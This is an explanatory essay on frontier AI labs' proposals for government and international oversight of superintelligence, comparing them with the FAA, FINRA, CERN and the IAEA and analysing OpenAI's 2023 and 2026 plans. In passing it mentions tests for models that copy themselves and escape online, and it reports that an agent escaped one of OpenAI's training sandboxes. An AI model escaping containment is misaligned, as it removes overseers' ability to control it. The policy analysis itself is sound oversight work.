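# What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind want governments and international bodies to do about superintelligence

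## What powers could a government or an international body have over an AI lab?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, meaning they train some of the world's most capable general AI models. Since 2023 all three have asked governments to regulate that work. Their requests include an international inspectorate for AI, a US agency that could keep a model off the market, an industry-funded standards body, and agreed limits on how capable AI may become. Little of this is law. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after the labs' leaders publicly supported more oversight in September 2026.

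OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are public benefit corporations (for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns to shareholders). Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive, and the company's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which says it aims to build AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and safe. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu has run it since August 2026, when its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) quoted Hassabis as calling artificial general intelligence "close at hand".

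### What the labs expect to build

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, or than AGI, in most domains. There is no agreed way to measure either, and the labs do not all define them the same way. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei instead uses the term "powerful AI", which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it is likely if current trends hold for another year or two.

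In the United States, "superintelligence" now also has a misleading official sense. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a September 29 order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", and agencies now write "Super Intelligence". But Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order takes its definition from an existing statute on AI. That statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set, which would include a spam filter. The labs' proposals use the industry's much narrower sense of superintelligence.

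These powers mainly concern the end stage, the period in which AI goes from matching people to exceeding them at most work, including AI research. This period is unusual because a lab whose models can do research can use them to help build the next model, which may then be even better at research. Recursive self-improvement is the name for this process, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. It happens by degrees and has partly begun, since Amodei says models write most of the code at the major AI companies. Part of the difficulty for governments is time. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei expects AI to go from "an amusing toy" to his "country of geniuses" in about as long.

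### Six powers, from the weakest to the strongest

A state could hold six kinds of power over a lab. In rising order, beginning with the one that leaves the lab freest:

1. Receive reports. Under California's SB 53, large developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.
2. Test models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let a US government center evaluate models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
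3. Set standards. The heads of all three labs want a single body to write standards for frontier models and certify that labs meet them, as Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reported.
4. Block a release, or reverse one. A US directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer.
5. Limit training or the pace of progress. Amodei has suggested that a lab should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.
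6. Run or own the project. The US government did this with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project.

The powers are listed in order of how much of the lab's own decision the state takes over. A reporting law leaves every decision with the company and relies on embarrassment, lawsuits or later legislation to change the company's behavior. Testing gives officials knowledge that does not depend on the company's word. A standard defines which test results pass and which fail, but a fail changes nothing unless somebody has blocking power, the legal authority to stop, delay or reverse a model's training or release.

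A state can acquire the higher of these powers before the lower ones, as the June directive shows. The government used export-control law, which is meant to keep sensitive goods and knowledge out of foreign hands, to bar all foreign nationals from the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specifics about the security concern, and the company could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. This is only one side's account, but it describes a government reversing a release within hours without pointing the company to any standard the models had failed.

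The step from blocking releases to limiting training matters most in the end stage. An aircraft endangers passengers only once it flies, so a check before it enters service catches most of the danger. But a lab can keep a model in-house and use it for research, and a rule that takes effect at release doesn't apply to that model. VandeHei and Allen relay reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models, which already run on the companies' computers, can no longer be safely released.

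This is why some proposals call for more direct intervention in a lab's work. One is to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Another is pacing, which *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses to mean slowing gains in capability so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Senator Bernie Sanders has asked Congress to go further by pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence altogether. Any such rule also has to specify which models it covers, usually by setting a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the rule applies.

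An international body could in principle hold any of the six powers, but only to the extent allowed by the states that created it by treaty. It would have no police, and it could act on a company only through the government of the country where the company or its data centers are located. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate that OpenAI took as its model in 2023, works within that limit. Without the backing of the United States, such a body would have very little power over any of the three companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco and Google DeepMind, though based in London, has a parent company in California.

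### Institutions the labs take as models

Amodei's preferred comparison is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new aircraft design until the FAA certifies it, which requires the manufacturer to show through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets published airworthiness standards. The FAA can also ground aircraft already in service, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people. Under a similar system for AI, models would undergo testing and audits, and the government could have a release "blocked or reversed" if the results were bad enough.

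The analogy with aviation is limited because airworthiness standards rest on decades of accident investigation and well-understood physics, and nobody has a comparable account of what makes a large AI model safe. But aviation does show that a regulator can have full legal power to refuse approval and still depend on the company for most of what it knows. The FAA delegates much of its checking to the manufacturers' own employees, a practice that congressional investigators criticized heavily after the MAX crashes.

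The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees US brokerage firms, is a self-regulatory organization, meaning an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. With few exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the public has to join. FINRA examines its members and can fine, suspend or expel them, and expulsion puts most brokers out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. This arrangement lets an overseer pay market salaries and draw on people who know the industry. It also risks regulatory capture, where the regulated firms shape the rules to serve their own interests. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single broker can easily dictate terms. A body for frontier AI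 would have perhaps half a dozen important members, so it would in effect be negotiating each rule with the companies that had to obey it.

Twelve European governments founded CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to build particle accelerators together. Member states pay roughly in proportion to national income, each has one vote on the governing council, and the founding convention rules out military work. CERN owns and runs its machines, but it does not inspect anyone and has no authority over physicists who work elsewhere. Governments would jointly run an AI project modeled on CERN, which puts it at the top of the list of powers. The project would not constrain private labs unless the same governments also restricted what those labs could do outside it.

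None of these institutions deals with AI. The US body that does is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, which Carvao (2025) read as a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". It is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older acronym is still used.

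NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating models for abilities that bear on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and helping industry develop voluntary standards. The list doesn't include the power to demand a model from an unwilling lab or to block a model's release. It does include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so the unit that examines the labs' models is also responsible for defending American technology companies abroad. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three of CAISI's senior officials would move to the White House. That would change whom they answer to, but not the center's legal powers.

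### Constraining a lab and ratifying its choices

Constraining a lab means making it act differently than it would have chosen to, while ratifying means giving legal force or official approval to what the lab already does or has decided to do. Amodei's suggested law would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop entirely, found the offer so small that it nearly left him speechless. A law requiring 14 days would ratify Anthropic's practice, while one requiring 90 would constrain the company by making it wait 76 days longer than it does now.

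A rule can probably constrain a lab even if the lab asked for it. A lab may want to slow down but refuse to do it alone while its rivals race ahead, in which case a law that binds everyone changes what the lab does, even though its own chief executive lobbied for it. Amodei argues along these lines: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, instead attributes the lobbying to regulatory capture. As VandeHei and Allen report his argument, the plan imposes fixed costs that a big lab with a single family of models can absorb, and it does not work for the many small custom models that other businesses use. If he is right, the law would mostly constrain companies other than the big labs. Both explanations predict that a big lab will ask for regulation, so we can't tell which is true from the request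 alone.

Four more specific questions do better.

1. Can the body stop a lab against its will? A body that needs the lab's consent to test a model, or to delay one, cannot.
2. Who writes the standard? A lab that drafts the pass mark, or employs most of the people competent to draft it, can put the mark where its own models already stand. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, from 2023, called for people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, and conceded that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for it.
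3. Does compliance cost the lab something it would not have paid anyway? The cost may be money, delay or a lost lead over competitors. Amodei has disclosed that Anthropic recently put off the start of training for its next model by six weeks. A law requiring the same six weeks would have cost it nothing extra.
4. Does the lab still support the rule when it is close to becoming law? Endorsing a principle is cheap. A bill has definitions, penalties and a starting date, and a lab that liked the principle can find a reason to oppose any of them.

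One proposal can do well on some of these and badly on others. Suppose Congress created an agency with full power to block releases, then told it to apply a standard that the labs had written. The agency could stop a lab against its will, but it might never need to, because every lab would have made sure it could pass. The June directive had the opposite problem. Anthropic had no hand in writing it, and it stopped the company's models and plainly hurt the company, but it was still a poor rule because it gave other labs no standard to build to.

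Anthropic supported SB 53 until it was enacted and helped to pass it. But SB 53 is a reporting law, and Anthropic was already publishing much of what such laws require. Its support would be better evidence that it would accept constraints if the bill had threatened to delay a model it wanted to sell.

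## What did OpenAI ask for in 2023, and would it work like the nuclear watchdog?

On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. On May 22, *Governance of superintelligence*, a short OpenAI post by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority for superintelligence, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

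### The May 2023 post

The three authors wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and they suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a joint project that would take in many existing efforts. Or everyone could agree to limit how fast AI capability at the frontier grows each year, with a new organization to back the agreement.

A joint project would more or less end OpenAI as an independent lab, while a yearly limit on capability growth would leave every lab in business but slow the leader most, since the others could keep catching up. GPT-4 was widely considered the best model at the time, so OpenAI appeared to be offering to give up more than anyone else. But OpenAI named no rate and no unit of measurement. To enforce a yearly percentage limit, someone would have to decide how to measure capability, and a lab could probably satisfy any single index by holding back only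 on the skills it covers.

OpenAI expected that the world would eventually also need the international authority. It would cover any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power ("compute"). It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a lab deployed a model, and set how securely the lab had to guard it. OpenAI thought that tracking compute and energy use gave some hope that this could work. The authority would focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and leave individual countries to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

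Companies would first volunteer to do some of what such an agency might one day require. Individual countries would follow, and the international agency would come last. This order is practical because a company can change its practice in a week, while a treaty takes years. It also means that the labs write the first version of the rules, and a legislature that simply adopted them would be making the labs' existing practice law, even if that law looked strict.

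Companies and open-source projects could develop models below the threshold without licenses or audits. The authors judged the risks of 2023's AI to be comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the exemption covered everything OpenAI was then selling. They gave no figure for the threshold, so nobody can say whether OpenAI's models have crossed it since.

OpenAI also argued in the post against stopping altogether, because preventing superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. But a yearly limit on capability needs much of the same surveillance, since a lab that can hide from inspectors can exceed a limit as easily as it can break a ban. OpenAI's own proposal therefore depends on that surveillance being feasible, and if it is feasible, one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for building superintelligence is weaker.

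### Altman's licensing agency

Altman's testimony dealt with what a single country could do. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific rules. Altman said he would form an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and revoke the license if needed. Models would have to pass the agency's safety tests before deployment, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. He would also require audits by independent experts. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether such an agency should be able to put a company out of business, Altman agreed that it clearly should.

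This is considerable blocking power, but Altman wanted it for future systems on the way to AGI and said that the models of the day did not call for it. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was also softer than his spoken answers. It suggested "licensing or registration" above a threshold of capabilities, and registration only requires a lab to tell the government what it is doing, while licensing makes it wait for permission. A month later, in *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), he supported registration, disclosure and licensing together for future generations of the most capable models. He left open how to define those models and how to avoid burdening smaller firms.

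Others in the room had doubts. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted existing regulators to oversee particular uses of AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported an agency, warned of regulatory capture and of requirements that only big companies could meet. Senator Josh Hawley thought agencies were usually captured, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Altman responded to the concern about small firms by saying that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies.

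Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that an agency without money and scientific expertise would lose to the companies every time, a point that seems more familiar in AI policy now than it was then. Altman's exchange with Senator Kennedy supports that warning. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new agency. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send the names of people who were qualified. It is not encouraging for a regulator to hire from a list drawn up by a company it regulates, but in 2023 few people outside the labs knew how to test a frontier model, and it is hard to see where else the names would have come from.

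OpenAI later stopped pressing for this agency. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he emphasized innovation, which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier call for licensing.

### How nuclear inspection works

The IAEA dates from 1957 and is an autonomous part of the United Nations system. Under its Statute, it promotes peaceful nuclear energy and checks that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The Statute lets inspectors check projects that the agency assists, but it gives them no general right to enter a country, so any other inspection requires the state's agreement.

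Most states have agreed to the agency's checks because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article III, which Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA quotes, obliges every member state without nuclear weapons to accept "safeguards", the agency's term for its checks. Each state then signs its own agreement, based on a template, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Under the template, the state accepts checks on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The template also protects the state by requiring the agency to demand only the minimum information it needs, guard commercial secrets, and get the state's consent to each inspector.

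The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and declares them to the agency, whose inspectors then verify them with their own measurements. The state divides its facilities into zones. In each zone, the material present at the start of a period, plus whatever came in, minus whatever went out, should equal the material present at the end. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". Small differences are normal because no measurement is exact, so the agency has to state its margin of error along with the amount.

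Inspectors look for the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb. The agency puts it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. According to Nuclear Engineering International, inspectors count fuel assemblies, rods and containers of powder, measure some of them, and compare the results with the declared figures. Between visits, the agency relies on tamper-proof seals and cameras. The IAEA (2015) reports that in 2014 this took more than 2,700 inspections and design checks, over 23,000 seals, and 131 million euros from the regular budget, which is very little for a job this important.

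During routine inspections, inspectors can go only to the points in a facility through which nuclear material should flow. Iraq was able to run a secret weapons program despite its agreement with the IAEA because the system concentrated on what states had declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement aimed at undeclared activity. According to the IAEA's overview of safeguards, a state that accepts the protocol must open every building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice and sometimes at two hours' notice, and let inspectors take environmental samples elsewhere.

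If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a committee of member states. The board calls on the state to fix the violation and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. It can make the same reports when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone missing. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can cut off assistance, ask for its materials back and suspend the state's membership privileges. Governments decide whether to impose economic sanctions or use force.

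### OpenAI asked for more than an IAEA

Compared with this, the authority in the 2023 post is a much stronger body than the one it was supposed to resemble.

| Power OpenAI proposed | Does the IAEA have it? |
|---|---|
| Inspect systems | Yes, where a state has an agreement, and mainly at declared sites |
| Require audits | Yes, of nuclear accounts and operating records |
| Test compliance with safety standards | Only for projects it assists, or where states request it |
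| Restrict deployment | No general power; national regulators license reactors |
| Require a level of security | No general power; it publishes guidance and states decide |

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, and Graham used it as his example when he questioned Altman. So OpenAI described something closer to a global nuclear regulator with inspectors like the IAEA's. No such body exists for nuclear power. States have kept control of reactor licensing for almost seventy years, and they would have to give up that control for AI.

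There is one partial precedent for this. When a state asks the IAEA for help with a project, the agency can examine the reactor's design, approve or reject it, and insist on its own safety measures. The state accepts this because it wants the help. An AI agency could strike a similar bargain if it had something that states and labs wanted, most obviously advanced chips. Altman hinted at this in the Senate when he said that the chip supply chain, and American power over the companies in it, could make international standards workable. But the United States would hold that leverage, and an international agency could use it only if Washington agreed.

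Enforcement would be at least as hard. In June 2025 the IAEA warned that Iran was violating its non-proliferation commitments (Global Issues, *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use*, 2025). Days later, Israel began bombing Iran. The agency could establish the violation, but it had no say in how governments responded.

The comparison is most awkward over who gets inspected, because the treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. The five states it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty, and they also hold vetoes on the Security Council. Britain accepts inspections voluntarily, and its 2018 agreement lets it exclude material for national security reasons (UK government, 2018). If governments copied this arrangement for AI, inspectors could visit a data center in Brazil but would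 need US permission to visit one in California, and the United States or China could veto any action against its own labs. OpenAI's proposal covers "any effort" above the threshold, with no exception for great powers. The US government would therefore have to accept a kind of inspection for its AI companies that it has never accepted for its nuclear weapons.

### What could an AI inspector count?

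Nuclear inspection works as well as it does because plutonium and enriched uranium are very hard to make and leave physical traces, and because physicists know roughly how much of each a bomb requires. AI has no ingredient quite like these. Data and algorithms are easy to hide, and the finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that fits on ordinary storage devices.

The most advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to nuclear material. Only a few companies can make them, training a frontier model takes a great many, and a building full of them uses so much electricity that it is difficult to hide. An inspector could count the chips, seal them and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. But the same chips that train a dangerous model can answer customers' questions or forecast the weather, so the inspector would also have to find out what they were used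 for.

Something like nuclear material accounting might be possible for computing power. An inspector could work out how many operations a data center could have performed in a year and subtract the jobs the company declared and documented. Suppose the center has 100,000 chips, each doing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Its capacity for the year is about 1.3×10²⁷ operations. If the inspector can match 95 percent of that to declared jobs, the remaining 5 percent is about 6×10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, so the unaccounted-for compute at this one site would be more than half of a frontier training run. The accounts would have to be very accurate to rule out undeclared training.

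Model weights are a worse problem because they can be copied. Material accounting can detect stolen plutonium because the theft leaves less in the inventory. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Counting therefore does little to contain a dangerous model once it exists, which may be why OpenAI also wanted the international authority to set levels of security.

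I think there is also a more basic difference — or rather, one that would remain even with perfect accounts.

A nuclear inspector checks for a known violation, the diversion of material from civilian use, and can do so without judging whether the reactor is safe. An AI lab, however, could declare every chip and every operation truthfully and still train a model that nobody can control. The authority could use compute figures to decide which labs to test, but it would still need a safety test. In 2023 OpenAI called making a superintelligence safe an open research question, so its proposed authority would have had to check compliance with a standard that nobody yet knew how to write.

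### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant for. Suppose a treaty sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because, in the first year, training a model that can help design a biological weapon takes that much computation. Suppose also that better algorithms cut this requirement to a third every year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

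| Years after the treaty | Operations needed for the same model | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0×10²⁶ | 100% |
| 1 | 3.3×10²⁵ | 33% |
| 2 | 1.1×10²⁵ | 11% |
| 3 | 3.7×10²⁴ | 4% |

After three years, a developer can train the dangerous model with a twenty-seventh of the computation, far below the threshold. If the first training run cost $100 million, the later one costs under $4 million, even if chips get no cheaper. If the requirement only halves each year, it still falls to an eighth of the threshold after three years. Missing compute also becomes a bigger problem for the inspector. The 5 percent that went missing in the earlier example was not enough to train this model at the start, but a year later it is enough to train it almost twice.

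The authority could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but it would then have to license training runs that cost a few million dollars. That would include runs by startups, universities and open-source projects, which OpenAI wanted to exempt. The authority can cover every dangerous model and still exempt small developers only while dangerous models are expensive to train.

Altman partly anticipated this, telling the Senate that a compute threshold would have to change, and might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on capability, such as whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Capability describes the danger better than compute does, but a lab finds out what a model can do only after training at least part of it, which is too late for a license to train. The lab does know in advance how much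 compute it will use. A sensible rule would probably use compute to decide who has to notify the authority before training, and capability tests to decide what happens next.

The threshold also has to be quick to change. Amending the IAEA's Statute requires a two-thirds vote and then acceptance by two-thirds of the member states, which could take years. But the board can add new materials to the list of those that count as fissionable without an amendment. An AI treaty would need a similar shortcut for its threshold, especially in the end stage, when the rate of improvement could suddenly increase.

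### Critics of the comparison

The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, responded in June 2023 that if the alarmists are right about AI and their solution is an IAEA, "we're already doomed". The nuclear record gives this some support. Iraq hid a weapons program from the inspectors. Under the standard agreement, a state has to accept inspections only while it remains in the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

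Defenders of the IAEA can answer that it learned from Iraq, and that only nine states have nuclear weapons although many more could have built them. It is hard to say how much of that is due to inspections rather than alliances and the fear of retaliation. Even a generous view of the record doesn't fully answer the objection, because the world has survived several failures of nuclear inspection and might not survive one failure with a superintelligence. OpenAI's better reply is that it asked for powers the IAEA lacks, including the power to restrict deployment. Hudson's criticism then applies more to the name than to the proposal, and the difficulty becomes whether powerful states would ever agree to those powers.

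Another criticism is that no single body could do the job. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the IAEA idea soon after OpenAI proposed it, but the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the search for one institution had faded in less than a year. The paper predicted a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no one in overall charge, like those that deal with climate change. Different bodies could handle scientific assessment, standards, the sharing of benefits and security. Small groups of countries could move ahead without waiting for everyone, and much of the work could begin without a treaty.

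The Carnegie paper disagrees with OpenAI less than it seems to. OpenAI's 2023 proposal limited the agency almost entirely to existential risk, so it could be one institution among several, and the Carnegie paper includes preparing for the risks of AGI among the tasks of collective security. The paper also acknowledges that overlapping bodies leave gaps and let dissatisfied countries choose the forum that suits them. Those weaknesses are tolerable for most AI policy but much harder to accept for superintelligence, because a developer could avoid inspection by working in a single country that inspectors could not enter.

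## What does OpenAI ask governments to do now?

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that AI companies work with the US government voluntarily. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, submitted the company's proposals after the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Argues Case For AI-Friendly US Rules* reported that companies would share information about their models "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". Those that did would get liability protections, including preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws on the security of frontier models. Under this proposal, a company could release a model without federal approval or testing.

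Altman was blunter in the Senate that May. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how much a European-style system of prior government approval would harm America in the AI race, Altman said it would be disastrous. Two years earlier he had asked senators for an agency to license AI, but only future systems, so the two statements don't quite contradict each other. Still, by 2025 AI was much closer to those systems, and he had stopped asking for licenses. OpenAI has since moved back toward binding rules, though not as far as licensing.

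### One approach for today's AI, another for superintelligence

OpenAI can sound relaxed about regulation in some documents and alarmed in others because it has two situations in mind. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) describes both. In one, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI argued that most developers, open-source models and almost all uses of AI at roughly the 2025 level should then face minimal new regulation, and certainly not fifty different state laws. In the other, superintelligence arrives faster than society can adapt. OpenAI doubted that typical regulation could do much in that case and expected instead to work closely with the executive branches of several countries, particularly on the risks of bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

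An executive branch can act much faster than a legislature, which helps if the end stage is short. But it answers to fewer people, and a company that works closely with officials may be more of a partner than a regulated firm. OpenAI accepted that the whole field might have to slow down to study systems close to recursive self-improvement, and it thought it was obvious that nobody should deploy a superintelligence without being able to align and control it.

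In April, Altman (2026) went a little further in *Our principles*. He wrote that democratic processes, not only AI labs, should settle the key decisions about AI. He also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other labs to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is close to a promise to pause, but he did not say who would decide when such a period had begun or ended.

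### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI sets out what it wants from Washington most clearly in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a nine-page blueprint, published on June 2, for a federal law. The plan relies on what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", in which a few states pass similar laws first and Congress then turns them into a national one. OpenAI named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as models for Congress to build on.

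**Who is covered.** The strictest duties would fall on developers of "the most capable" models, but OpenAI left others to set the exact threshold. SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue test, and puts its heaviest duties on developers that take in more than $500 million a year. OpenAI prefers thresholds based on capability, as Altman did in 2023. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the intended targets were a handful of well-resourced labs, and that startups and most open models should be left out. The threshold matters to a growing company because crossing it would trigger both an audit and a federal evaluation.

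Each company would test whether its models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they show signs of misalignment, loss of control or progress toward recursive self-improvement. It would publish a safety framework and explain why any remaining risk was acceptable. Once a year it would hire an outside auditor to check that it was following the rules, including its own framework. Most of this resembles what the large labs already do or what state law already requires of them. The annual audit would be the main addition for a lab that has not had one.

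*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), which marks up the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, found a gap in this arrangement. The lab writes the framework and the report and decides what to redact. The auditor, whom the lab pays, checks compliance but has no mandate to judge the redactions. Khan proposes that the lab file an unredacted copy with a regulator in confidence.

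OpenAI would require a CAISI evaluation before the public release of the most capable models. This is a big change from the voluntary scheme of 2025. The proposal also went further than the White House executive order issued that week, which relied on voluntary testing. OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at CAISI to do the testing, while the administration had put the National Security Agency in charge, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

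CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, then recommend changes. OpenAI says CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. Khan describes the result as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" (a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses). A company that ignored a warning could face immediate embarrassment and later lawsuits. Khan thinks this arrangement is workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, because a lawsuit can't undo one.

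Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. In an invented example, the deadline is 45 days and CAISI evaluates one model at a time, taking 15 days for each. If five labs submit models in the same week, CAISI finishes three in time, and the other two can be released before it has examined them. Khan would give CAISI a fixed extension instead. In this example, an extra 30 days would be enough for all five.

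There is a reasonable case for some deadline, because without one an underfunded agency could block a model indefinitely by not getting round to evaluating it, a power nobody had voted to give it. But OpenAI's version makes the evaluation weakest when CAISI is busiest, which is likely to be when several labs are racing to release models. A draft House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan implies funding of about $100 million a year, and Khan expects much of that to go on paying experts who could otherwise work at the labs.

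OpenAI defends not giving CAISI a veto by arguing that several sources of expertise are better than one gatekeeper. Khan also considers it a legitimate liberal value to prevent a single government censor from controlling what a company can release to the public. But the government can block a release anyway, as its June order to Anthropic showed. If CAISI has no blocking power, officials can still issue such orders, and they don't need an evaluation to do so. A statute that let CAISI block a model, on published grounds and with a right of appeal, might protect labs better than the blueprint does.

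**Models that stay inside the lab.** OpenAI proposed that outside organizations certified by CAISI periodically assess the powerful models a company keeps for its own research, the monitoring of those models, security, and progress toward recursive self-improvement. The assessors would report to CAISI. This is probably the blueprint's most useful clause for the end stage, because it would let officials see the models that matter most at that point, though it would give them no authority to act on them.

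**Incident reporting.** Companies would report "critical safety incidents" involving deployed models, including dangerous behavior and unauthorized access to model weights. Khan notes that Congress imposed a similar duty for cyberattacks in 2022 and that four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. The duty is also poorly suited to open models, because a developer that has published a model's weights cannot see what happens to the copies.

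The limit to deployed models was a serious omission, which OpenAI partly repaired in September. Lehane then called for prompt written notice to any organization whose security a model breaches during development or testing, if the model gets into protected systems or data. OpenAI had reason to be thinking of its own experience, because an agent had escaped from one of its training sandboxes, the sealed environments in which a lab lets a model practice.

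In 2025 OpenAI offered to cooperate in return for protection from liability. Its blueprint now rejects "blanket safe harbors" and would keep companies accountable for severe harms, but OpenAI did not define a severe harm or say what standard of care a company would have to meet.

OpenAI kept its request for preemption. Once the federal framework is in place, Congress would override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", but states could still legislate on matters such as child protection and electricity. Khan's main worry is that preemption takes effect as soon as a law says so, while the tests and trained assessors meant to replace the state laws could take years to develop. OpenAI's wording puts the framework first, but it would delay compulsory evaluation until CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". Congress could therefore enact the entire blueprint,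 override SB 53, and still have no federal evaluation for some time. A clause keeping each state law in force until its federal replacement was working would solve this.

Khan's markup makes it possible to separate what OpenAI settled from what it left to others.

| Provision | What OpenAI settled | What others still have to build |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only the most capable models | The threshold |
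| CAISI evaluation | Compulsory, before public release, with no veto | Test methods, and the staff to run them |
| Deadline | The developer may release if CAISI is late | The number of days |
| Audits | Annual and independent | Common standards and enough qualified auditors |
| Self-improvement | CAISI treats it as an urgent priority | Any agreed way to measure it |
| Incident reports | A duty to report | The definition, the time limit and the recipient |
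| Preemption | State laws on the same risks give way | The boundary of "the same" risks |

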